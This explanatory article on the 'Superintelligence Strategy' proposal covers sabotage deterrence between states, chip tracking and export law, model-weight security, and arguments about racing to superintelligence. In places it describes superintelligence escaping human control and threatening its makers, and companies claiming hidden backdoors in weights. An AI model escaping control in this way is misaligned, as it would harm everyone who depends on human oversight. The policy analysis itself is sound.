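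In the LessWrong post, Hendrycks recommended that AI companies have security that could stop terrorists and disloyal insiders, and argued that protection against a superpower was much harder to achieve and less important. A government that followed this advice would deliberately leave its most valuable technology open to its strongest rival. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability when they limited missile defenses, but each already had a large arsenal that the other could not destroy.

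Inspections would let states rely less on spying. The model is the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed surveillance flights over their territory. States could use their ability to disable a project as leverage to demand access. Inspectors could then tell projects aimed at superintelligence from large datacenters that serve ordinary customers, which might otherwise look like targets.

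Inspectors could steal what they see, so in the LessWrong post Hendrycks suggested that AI systems might do the inspecting. An AI would examine the code and report only a yes or no on whether the project complied with the rules. Both sides would first have to trust the inspecting AI, and Hendrycks presented this as a research project for when the technology allowed it.

The paper also raises the possibility of joint off-switches for shutting down AI projects. A state that could stop a rival's recursion this way would have no reason to attack. But each side would have to be able to use the switch alone, because a switch that needed everyone's consent would not stop a state determined to continue. A government that agreed to this would be giving its rival control of some of its own most important computers.

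These measures require very different amounts of cooperation. A state can choose a remote site or announce a red line by itself, but inspections and off-switches need an agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms of MAIM require no new treaties and that the more stable forms include verification and enforcement. States can leave such agreements. The United States withdrew from both treaties used as models, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, and Russia left Open Skies in 2021.

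### A description and a recommendation

The proposal combines a claim that AI powers already hold each other in check with a recommendation that they preserve this arrangement and make it safer.

Hendrycks and colleagues vary in how strongly they claim that MAIM describes the present situation. In the paper's abstract, they write that it "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in." In the executive summary, they write that states are "already approaching" such a situation, and in the list of common questions, that the dynamic "may soon exist." The essay in Time also says "may soon," and predicts that MAIM will become the default as nations recognize the possibility. Hendrycks was more cautious still on the podcast, where he told Frazier that he was describing where the world might be later and was not claiming that China was discussing anything of the kind.

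The strongest wording of the claim is partly defensible, because in 2025 the major powers could spy on and disrupt one another's AI projects. But deterrence also requires a threat that the rival believes. Hendrycks himself said that officials in Beijing had probably not thought about the matter, in which case they were neither deterring anyone nor being deterred. A reader of the center's newsletter, citing the journalist Robert Wright, objected that if the leading American companies were as close to superintelligence as they said, a rational adversary should already have been sabotaging them, and there was no visible sign of it. Successful covert sabotage might leave no visible sign, however, and a rival that was stealing the results might prefer to let the work continue.

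*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* accepts a more modest version of the claim, that a regime of threatened sabotage "may be a default," but expresses considerable uncertainty about how likely such a regime is, what it would look like and whether it would be stable.

Some of this thinking had entered American policy debate by September 2026. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reported on a call for the United States to consider attacking Chinese datacenters to keep China from reaching AGI, and to begin preparing drills. WinFuture's German report *Irrer Vorschlag* ("crazy proposal," 2026) connects the idea with Jacob Stokes and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. This was one expert's recommendation, and it came nearly a year after Hendrycks and Khoja predicted that norms would shift toward accepting such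 measures. An American option to strike China is also only half of MAIM, which requires Washington to accept that China could do the same to American projects.

Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks. They want states to make conditional threats so that nobody has to carry them out. The executive summary moved closer to this position after publication. In the version Hendrycks posted on the day of release, states trying to survive "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects." In the revised expert version, they "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence." The revision also narrows the target from any competitor's project to a destabilizing one.

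The denial is fair but incomplete. The advice does include preparing for attacks, since a threat is credible only if the state could carry it out. The essay in Time calls for the United States to expand its cyberattack capabilities and increase its surveillance of rival AI programs.

A LessWrong reader who promoted the post to the site's curated selection thought it a great effort overall, but complained that the paper kept presenting what its writers wanted as inevitable. This looked to the reader like an attempt at a self-fulfilling prophecy. The complaint has some merit, although the problem is hard to avoid when writing about deterrence. A deterrence regime exists largely in what governments expect of one another, so a widely read paper that tells officials to expect sabotage helps create the situation it describes. The prediction is therefore a weak reason to adopt the policy. If states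 can choose whether to build such a regime, its supporters have to show that it would be better than the alternatives.

### How MAIM differs from MAD

The name MAIM evokes nuclear deterrence, and early descriptions of the idea used the same vocabulary. In the Time essay, a rival's destabilizing project "will provoke retaliation," and the paper's conclusion also refers to a retaliatory response. Hendrycks was already qualifying the comparison that month. He told Frazier that he had chosen the acronym largely to allude to MAD, but that there were many differences.

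By September the distinction between MAD and MAIM had become central to Hendrycks's defense of the proposal. In Hendrycks and Khoja's account, MAD works through retaliation, so a state holds back its weapons and promises to use them if somebody attacks. MAIM works through pre-emption, so a state disables a rival's project when it sees the project as an imminent threat, even though the rival has not attacked anyone.

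| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat should prevent | a nuclear first strike | a bid for sole control of superintelligence |
| When a state carries it out | after an attack | before the project succeeds |
| Main target | the attacking country | the AI project |
| What the state has to know | who attacked | how close the rival is |
| Expected duration | no planned end | some years |

This answers some of the objections that critics had taken from nuclear strategy. Wildeford and Delaney had argued that retaliation under MAIM would be unreliable and that a victim might not know who had sabotaged its project. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that neither point matters much for pre-emption. A developer who expects somebody to wreck the project has reason to hesitate, whether or not it could later prove who did it. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, which works by convincing the other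 side that it will not get what it wants, whereas MAD relies mainly on the threat of punishment.

The change from retaliation to pre-emption also means that a state can no longer wait for an unmistakable event before it acts. It has to judge from incomplete intelligence whether a rival is months or years from superintelligence, and could start a needless conflict by acting too early or lose by acting too late. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information makes conflict more likely, but argue that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence itself and would exist without MAIM. In their view, red lines and inspections would reduce that danger.

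MAIM is also meant to do less than MAD, which has helped prevent nuclear war for decades. MAIM would only have to hold off a destabilizing project for some years, until states could move to a form of deterrence they could verify.

### How the standoff ends

Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades, and they leave open the possibility of building superintelligence. They hope states will hold back from a recursion while profiting from less dangerous uses of AI. Growing wealth and trade would give states more to lose from conflict, and relations would improve. States could then begin a slow recursion under multilateral supervision, accepting only a low level of risk and negotiating in advance how to share the benefits. Hendrycks told Frazier that this would come "much later on."

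Hendrycks and Khoja explain how threats might lead to cooperation. Rivals who distrust each other will not accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect cheating and stop it. Spying and the capacity for sabotage are a crude way to do both. Governments would presumably prefer something less dangerous, so they would have a motive to negotiate inspections, which could gradually replace espionage. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that no government would hurry to accept inspectors without the threat.

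The Cold War offers some support for the first part of that path, since the superpowers negotiated arms control under the pressure of mutual vulnerability. It offers much less for the last part, because nuclear deterrence has outlasted several of the agreements that grew out of it, and the rivals never developed their most dangerous weapons together. The plan also depends on the standoff lasting long enough for relations to improve, even as chips and algorithms get better and a recursion needs fewer resources that a rival could see or disrupt.

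In 2025 Hendrycks assumed that AI companies would not stop voluntarily and relied on pressure between states to keep them from the final step. The 2025 paper's main red line was a recursion, and ordinary training runs could continue until a state approached it. The pause he called for in November 2026, which Constantin reported in *DealBook AGI panel* (2026), would begin well before the point at which rivals would be expected to intervene under the 2025 proposal.

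## Keeping AI chips and dangerous models from rogue actors

The threat of sabotage can restrain a government that has datacenters to lose and good reasons to avoid a war. Terrorists are harder to predict and have much less to lose, so the second part of the 2025 strategy tries to limit what they can do. Hendrycks and colleagues call this nonproliferation and apply it to "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. One of their examples is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The cult had limited expertise, and AI advice could give a similar group the expertise it lacks.

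The proposed controls cover the chips that train and run AI models, the models' weights, and how customers can use the models.

### When a technology should spread freely

Many useful technologies can also do harm, so Hendrycks and colleagues offer a test for deciding which ones to restrict. Under their test, a technology should spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers. If it helps attackers more, restrictions are debatable when the harm would stay local and necessary when it could grow into a catastrophe.

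*Superintelligence Strategy* places AI that can engineer pathogens or attack critical infrastructure in the most dangerous category. A virus can spread while researchers are still looking for a treatment. Power and water systems often run software that nobody has patched for years, because the operators cannot interrupt service or the developer has gone out of business. Defenders have to fix every flaw, since an attacker needs only one. Software that is updated frequently, such as the Chrome browser, is much easier to defend.

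The test is hard to apply to a model that finds software flaws, because the model might favor defenders when the target is a browser and attackers when it is a water plant. A developer who publishes the weights releases the model for both uses. Hendrycks and colleagues would judge a model by its most dangerous ability. They propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist, which would not affect most open models. Enforcing the ban would require measuring those skills, which is one purpose of the center's biology benchmarks.

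The balance could also change as defenders get better AI. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt this will happen soon enough, and cite the Strategic Defense Initiative, an expensive American program of the 1980s that never produced an impenetrable shield against nuclear missiles. One failed missile program is weak evidence about software, for which AI may soon write and test patches very quickly. But faster patches would not help an operator who cannot shut down a plant to install them.

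Their case against what they call the hands-off strategy depends on the same test. They say its supporters oppose any required testing for weapons-related abilities, favor selling chips to anyone who can pay, including adversaries, and encourage the open release of advanced American models. The supporters argue that rules would slow innovation and let China win, that chip controls would concentrate power, and that open release is safe because AI favors defenders.

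Hendrycks and colleagues reject this as neither credible nor coherent for national security. It is incoherent because it aims to keep the United States ahead of China but would sell China the chips and give it the models. On credibility, they have the stronger argument about biology, where defenses lag behind new threats. Their critique is less effective against someone who accepts only part of the position, such as someone who supports both export controls and open models, or who opposes chip tracking because of the power it gives governments. Hendrycks and colleagues mention the worry about concentrated power but do not answer it in their critique.

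### Keeping track of chips

The aim of compute security is to treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium." Inspectors track shipments of nuclear material, measure quantities before and after transit, and share information about suspicious buyers. Hendrycks and colleagues propose similar controls for chips, starting with licenses. A seller would apply to an agency such as the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, and identify the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Companies with a good record could be exempt from licensing if they reported every resale or relocation. This would create an inventory of where each chip should be.

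Officials would then check the inventory against the actual chips. Suppose a company in Singapore buys chips under a valid license and sends them on to China. An inspector visiting the company's site to check how it uses the chips would find them missing. Between visits, tamper-evident cameras could confirm that the chips were still there, and officials could use satellite images to look for undeclared datacenters. Violators would face fines, criminal charges or a ban on future purchases. Inspectors would also verify the disposal of old or broken chips, so that chips reported as scrapped could not be sold on the black market.

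Unlike uranium, a chip can be programmed to help track itself. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest changes to firmware, the code closest to the hardware, that would make a chip report its location and stop working in an unauthorized country. A chip might also need regular authorization from its supplier to keep running, or be blocked from connecting to chips outside an approved list, which would make it harder to assemble a secret cluster. They expect these features to reduce the number of working smuggled chips but do not claim the features would be unbreakable.

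Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a location check works. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a signal to the chip. The chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives after a time *t* puts an upper limit on the distance *d*:

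*d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2

Here *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond, and the division by two accounts for the signal's round trip. A reply within two milliseconds means the chip is no more than 300 kilometers away. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer without getting the chip's secret key and answering from another device. GPS is less suitable because its signals do not penetrate datacenter walls and are easy to fake.

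The cost appears small for an industry of this size. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. They also estimated that the world would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, for a yearly total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million. A demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used ordinary Google cloud servers, so new landmarks may not be necessary.

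### Protecting weights and limiting misuse

Chip controls make it harder to train a dangerous model, but they offer much less protection once someone has stolen one and can remove its safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to guard against hackers, foreign officials who pressure traveling researchers, and employees who might leak a model because they believe everyone should have it. They recommend limiting access to the model's weights to staff who need it, along with simple precautions such as locking screens and closing the blinds during presentations. They also suggest that companies could announce that they had hidden backdoors in the weights, which might deter thieves whether or not it was true.

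Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to share intelligence about attackers and let companies vet job applicants more thoroughly. They worry more about the public release of a model that can help build weapons of mass destruction than about a rival state stealing one, because nobody can undo a release and terrorists are much more likely than states to use a biological weapon.

Most people use AI through services that the developer still controls, so the developer can add other safeguards. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and interrupt the model with the center's circuit breakers. Each safeguard should catch some of what the others miss. Know-your-customer checks, borrowed from suppliers of hazardous biological materials, would let the service answer questions from a verified virologist that it would refuse from a new anonymous account.

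The government would test these safeguards, since much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is classified. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer not to require licenses for models, because good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They would instead presume developers partly responsible when somebody uses their systems to cause great harm. This would give companies a reason to keep improving their safeguards, but a pandemic would cost more than any developer could pay, so liability alone would leave much of the risk with the public.

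Filters and customer checks work only while the developer controls access to the model, so publishing the weights makes both ineffective.

### How far chips resemble uranium

The best evidence for the comparison is how closely performance follows compute. A chart in Hendrycks and colleagues' paper shows a 96.5 percent correlation between the amount of computing used for a model and its performance on standard benchmarks, for models trained with roughly 10^22 to 10^25 operations. Chips are also easier to control than algorithms or data because they are physical objects that only a few companies can make well. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, from September 2025, puts the American share of the world's AI supercomputing capacity at 75 percent and China's at 15 percent. According to the fund, Huawei could produce only 200,000 AI chips a year, while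 annual Chinese demand for a single Nvidia model, the H20, was about 1.8 million.

The correlation is a weaker argument for chip controls than it looks. Models trained with more compute also tend to be newer and have better algorithms and data, so the chart does not isolate the effect of chips. Its horizontal scale is also logarithmic, with each step representing ten times as much compute, so halving a group's compute would move it only about a tenth of the way across the chart. Controls that stopped half of all smuggling would therefore do little to weaken the best model a smuggler could train, although they would halve the number of copies the smuggler could run.

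A larger problem for the analogy is that physics determines how much uranium a bomb needs, while the computing needed for a given AI ability falls as researchers find more efficient methods. If it halved every year, a training run that needs 32,000 chips today would need 1,000 of the same chips in five years, and fewer if the chips also improved. A threshold that catches every dangerous project today would then miss many. Hendrycks and colleagues say AI development could come to require less computing, but they discuss this as a reason for better inspections.

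Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, weaken the analogy further. Training an advanced model takes an enormous cluster of chips, but running it takes far fewer. A group that downloads a capable model from a developer such as China's DeepSeek can use it without owning the chips that trained it, and a chip inventory would not detect that group. The proposed ban on open-weight models with virologist-level skills is meant to address this, but an American law could not bind a Chinese developer, so the ban would need China's agreement.

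Chips also have far more civilian uses than weapons-grade uranium. The same processor can train a dangerous model or run an office assistant, and nobody can tell which by looking at it. The Action Fund quotes Nvidia comparing the security threat from commercial chip sales to that from jetliners and pickup trucks. AI computing is concentrated in large datacenters, which makes the problem more manageable because a licensing system could focus on big buyers and ignore people with a gaming computer.

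The uranium analogy therefore fits best when applied to training a leading model from scratch, which only large companies and states have the resources to do, and fits poorly when applied to using an existing model. Chip controls would do more to slow China than to stop a terrorist group, even though the nonproliferation part of the strategy mainly targets terrorists.

Hendrycks and colleagues hoped China would cooperate. They pointed out that the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear and chemical materials after the Soviet collapse, because neither country gained from letting terrorists have them. They argued that if Washington treated chips like fissile material, Beijing might too. American policy has since concentrated on keeping chips out of China itself.

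### Export rules and smuggling in late 2026

The US government allows Nvidia to sell its H200 processors to China case by case, but not its newer Blackwell chips, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Legal sales are compatible with the uranium model, since countries also trade in reactor fuel, but chip exports lack the tracking that the model includes. The United States exports chips around the world and then loses track of them, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*.

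Smugglers usually get chips to China through an intermediary. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that a shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. Shipments can range from a handful of chips to 10,000. The Financial Times found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China this way in three months of 2025.

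The Action Fund cites an estimate that 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion were smuggled in 2024. Any estimate of a black market is uncertain, and the fund was using this one to argue for a bill. But large-scale smuggling is no longer seriously disputed, because the head of Nvidia has acknowledged it.

In 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing the company's chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgment that the chips had reached China. Many of the questions were about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer under US investigation for diverting chips. Huang said he had learned of the investigation in 2024. Nvidia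 stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after getting the impression from inspections that Megaspeed did not want it to look at some of the equipment. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Huang maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules and had not knowingly sold restricted chips to anyone who would divert them. If that is true, it supports the case for better tracking, because a seller could obey the law and still not know where its products were. Senators were skeptical. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that the committee authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on December 17.

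The hearing also gave the clearest public account of a location technology already in use. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports Huang's statement that Nvidia had "developed and deployed" a system called Fleet Intelligence to detect and prevent smuggling. Nvidia had announced it a year earlier as a tool for customers to monitor their chips across datacenters. The company confirmed to Reuters that the system could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. Smugglers have no reason to install such a tool voluntarily, so its value for enforcement depends on who has to use it and who sees the results.

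### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exporters of advanced AI chips to have a way to verify that nobody has diverted them. Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group of eight House members introduced a companion bill that month, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

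The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 leaves the choice of method to the Commerce Department. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described legal amateur, notes that location checks are only one option and that periodic inspections could be enough. Rehman objects that a company could hide evidence before a scheduled visit, so inspections should be random or come at very short notice. The deadline for adding a security mechanism to chips also grew from 180 days in the original bill to a year. Both points matter for compute security as Hendrycks and colleagues imagined it, because smugglers can move the chips if they have enough warning.

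By December 2026, the bill was close to becoming part of the annual defense authorization act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. So were two related bills. The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict the equipment for making advanced chips (Rocco, *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*). Faisal reports that on the day of Huang's hearing, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach all three. Some of the political opposition came from industry. In September, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported that Nvidia and its competitor AMD were lobbying the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions. Congress had not yet passed the final package in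 early December.

Chip companies have objected to location checks. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Trade groups had earlier asked for a full review of the technology and warned of high costs. They also argued that many secure datacenters have no outside network connection, so their chips could not respond to a signal.

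The feasibility objection is now much weaker. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. But the Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop," and the H100 demonstration showed that the basic method works. Running it reliably on chips all over the world is harder. For disconnected datacenters, the bill allows audits or certification instead.

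The commercial objection is more serious. Foreign customers may distrust a chip that reports its location to an American company, and Chinese officials have already questioned Nvidia about the security of its products. Some customers might then turn to Huawei, although Chinese chips are still well behind. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a reply to critics from December 2025, predicts instead that tracking could let Washington approve more sales to trusted buyers, because without it the government has to either refuse exports to countries with a smuggling problem or accept the smuggling. This is plausible if the government relaxes other restrictions in return, but the bill alone would not guarantee that.

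Nvidia has also warned against "kill switches," which would allow chips to be disabled remotely. The fund replies that a location check does not read a chip's data or interfere with its work, and that companies would contact the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It also says the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes only bars interpreting the bill as requiring a kill switch or a geofence, which disables a chip outside a permitted area.

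The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's position on disabling chips has varied. Its undated list, *Action Fund Policy Priorities*, supports a national chip registry and geofencing that would make chips "unusable" in unauthorized countries. Hendrycks and colleagues had also proposed chips that shut themselves down. But when the fund defended the Chip Security Act, it presented the lack of such a feature as a strength. The fund may have changed its mind or accepted a weaker bill that could pass, but customers worried about where tracking might lead have some reason to note the difference.

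The Center for AI Safety Action Fund had supported most of the chip agenda from the start. Less than two weeks after the strategy paper appeared, the fund's *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration's AI Action Plan RFI* called for compulsory location checks, a licensing and notification system for export-controlled chips, and stronger enforcement. The fund also suggested turning the US AI Safety Institute toward export enforcement, a year after campaigning for money for the institute to test models. In its July 2025 AI plan, the White House told officials to explore location verification. The fund formally endorsed the Chip Security Act on March 2, 2026. Its priorities for preventing misuse include know-your-customer reporting and whistleblower protection.

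Even a working location system would miss the remote use of chips, a gap that senators raised at the December hearing. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Scott's complaint that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. These chips never leave their authorized buildings, so they would pass every location check. To catch this, the datacenter's owner would have to know who the customer was and what the customer was running. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced chip, verified before the chip could connect. This is close to the regular permission that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025. It would also give officials a way to shut a chip down, which the Action Fund has assured the industry the current bill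 does not require.

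## The case for racing to win

Chip controls also appeal to people who reject the idea of mutual vulnerability and want the United States to build superintelligence before China does. Keeping the best chips out of China protects the American lead. The best-known advocates of this race-to-win strategy think superintelligence could end in catastrophe, and that the world is more likely to avoid one if a democracy builds it first.

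Leopold Aschenbrenner made the argument most fully in "Situational Awareness," a book-length manuscript he released on June 4, 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people, until the company fired him that April. He expected AI that could do most knowledge work as soon as 2027, Lawfare reported, and he was raising money for an investment fund based on that forecast. The fund grew to more than $1.5 billion, according to a course page at Aalborg University.

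In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace," Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority." This would lead to an "eternal 1991," a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet collapse left the United States without a serious rival. A month later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style program to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

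Hendrycks and his co-authors describe the commission's proposal as a project to build superintelligence, a more ambitious goal than AGI. The difference matters because, as Katzke and Futerman (2025) point out in *The Manhattan Trap*, a state could gain from AGI by spreading it through its economy even if another state developed it first. A race makes most sense if the first to finish gains power that nobody else can match.

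### Why people who fear catastrophe would race

Aschenbrenner assumes that superintelligence would bring that kind of power. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, his chapter on China, he writes that it will give a decisive economic and military advantage and that the survival of the free world is at stake. He expects China to stay in the race because he thinks it can compete in computing power and algorithms. He also accuses American labs of treating security as an afterthought and practically handing their secrets to the Chinese Communist Party, according to the chapter summaries in BMann Consulting's *Situational Awareness*. If he is right, an American halt would change who finishes first but would not prevent superintelligence.

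Katzke and Futerman oppose the race, but they give a clear example of why a government might join it. Suppose the US government is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the US holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control. Holding back is then twice as likely to end in disaster, so a government focused on its own survival will build. The choice reverses only if the chance of a Chinese project falls below 10 percent, and supporters of racing doubt that any treaty could achieve that.

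The second reason to race is that a lead gives a country time for safety work. Aschenbrenner considers control of AI systems much smarter than humans an unsolved but solvable problem, and he expects the dangerous period to come during a rapid intelligence explosion. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to fix a fault and still be first, while one only two months ahead would lose its lead by doing so. People who worry about safety therefore have a reason to want speed now so that the leader can be cautious later, but the plan fails if the leader never decides to slow down.

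The third reason is that the winner might shape the world for a very long time. Aschenbrenner hopes an American victory would let very different values flourish, as the US Constitution's framers intended. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei named China as the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI and called its government an autocracy running a high-tech surveillance state. "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me," he wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026).

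### The reply in the strategy paper

Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this argument, including that superintelligence could put every other state at its owner's mercy, that rivals would not stop voluntarily, and that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable. They disagree about what would happen once an American project began. In their diagram of a superintelligence Manhattan Project, the United States wins in only one of six endings.

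| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| China sabotages the project | escalation |
| China does not interfere, gets ahead, controls its recursion and builds a superweapon | China crushes the United States |
| China does not interfere, gets ahead and loses control | human extinction |
| The United States stays ahead, keeps control and builds a superweapon | the United States crushes China |
| The United States stays ahead and keeps control, but gets no superweapon | escalation |
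| The United States stays ahead and loses control | human extinction |

Escalation can follow even if the project goes fairly well. If the United States controls its recursion but gets no superweapon, the balance of power hardly changes, but China still treats the attempt at a monopoly as a severe provocation. Hendrycks and colleagues call extreme escalation the typical outcome of such a project and extinction the worst foreseeable one.

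In the diagram, the project succeeds only if the United States escapes sabotage, stays ahead, controls the recursion and gets a superweapon out of it. The diagram contains no probabilities, but if each step had a 70 percent chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, the whole project would have about a 24 percent chance.

The diagram also leaves out what happens if the United States never starts racing. China could still build superintelligence and then use it against America or lose control of it. Supporters of racing only have to show that an American project improves the odds compared with holding back, so the diagram cannot settle whether to race. Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence, which would restrain China too, so their case against racing depends on how strong their case is that sabotage works.

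Hendrycks and colleagues also think supporters of racing accept far too much risk. Before the first atomic test, Manhattan Project scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test went ahead because calculations put the danger below that. The 10 percent chance in Katzke and Futerman's example is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would accept such odds to avoid losing, much as some people said "better dead than Red" during the Cold War. They expect the actual odds to be worse because they think a full-speed recursion with existing safeguards would probably end in loss of control.

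### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind the race and argue that these assumptions make it self-defeating. Their paper came out shortly before the 2025 strategy, and Katzke contributed to the strategy's draft, so the two critiques are not independent.

They begin by arguing, like Hendrycks and colleagues, that China or Russia might attack an American project to stop it. They add that the attacker might hope to keep the war limited. Rivals could erase the American lead by stealing the research, but preventing the theft would give them more reason to attack.

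Katzke and Futerman consider three ways to avoid this danger and reject them all. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have nobody to race against. Washington might try to hide the project, but the project's size makes that unlikely to work. Or China might hold back from attacking because it expects to win. That would require a very close race, and the United States would then lack the spare time that was supposed to make its project safe.

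Their first answer is hasty. A country could move toward superintelligence for commercial reasons before its generals had considered the military uses, and its rivals would still want to be ahead once the generals did. Their point about a close race is harder to answer because it puts two of the main reasons for racing in conflict. As China gets closer, the reason to hurry grows stronger, but a lead provides less time.

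Katzke and Futerman argue that the expected military advantage also makes loss of control more likely. A decisive lead probably requires very rapid improvement in AI, because other states could catch up or intervene if progress were gradual. Rapid improvement also gives researchers the least time to develop new methods of control. Any system powerful enough to defeat the world's armies would also threaten its makers if it escaped.

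The last danger is that a democracy that won the race might not remain one. The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that their country had over its rivals, and could use it to stage a coup. A race makes this danger worse because it favors speed and secrecy over public debate. Amodei raised a related worry in his January 2026 essay, where he ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments and admitted that this was awkward to say as the head of one.

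A small chance of war can reverse the result of the earlier calculation. If the American project also has a 15 percent chance of starting a war as bad as defeat, the chance of avoiding both disasters is 0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5 percent. Building then carries a 23.5 percent risk of disaster, compared with 20 percent for holding back. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that the argument for racing depends heavily on how rivals would react.

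Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate it with payoffs, where higher numbers are better:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10 for each | US 0, China 2 |
| United States races | US 2, China 0 | 1 for each |

If *p* is the chance that China holds back, the United States can expect a payoff of 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. Holding back is better whenever *p* is greater than one in nine, or about 11 percent, so inspections would not have to be perfect. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to explore how self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

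The result depends on how much the United States would gain by racing while China holds back. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, the United States would need to be at least 50 percent sure that China would hold back before doing the same. If it were above 10, the United States would race whatever China did. The situation would then be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing but both end up worse off than if neither had. Someone who wants the American dominance of 1991 to last forever probably does value victory above a standoff with an autocracy. Katzke and Futerman's three dangers are reasons to think that person overestimates the value of victory.

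Katzke and Futerman rely less on force than Hendrycks and colleagues, who expect states to break any treaty not backed by a threat of force. Katzke and Futerman think a shared understanding of the danger, supported by imperfect inspections, might be enough to keep an agreement going.

### Competing without a bid for monopoly

The 2025 strategy allows the United States to keep competing with China. Its third part, competitiveness, is mainly about putting AI to use. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country can invent a technology first and still fall behind. Britain, for example, introduced the tank in the First World War, but Germany adopted tanks more systematically and had the advantage early in the Second.

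"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that the armed forces secure a drone supply that does not depend on Chinese parts and use more AI in cyberattacks and in command and control. It warns that officers might click "accept" on whatever the AI suggests, so quickly that a small error could become a war. It puts more weight on requiring a human decision before any severe or escalatory attack than on having humans approve every minor engagement.

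The economic advice is mostly about Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. Many analysts put the chance of a Chinese invasion within a decade at 10 percent or more. China is spending heavily on its own chip industry, so losing Taiwan's factories would hurt the West's AI development much more than China's. Hendrycks and colleagues want subsidies for domestic chip factories and easier immigration for AI scientists.

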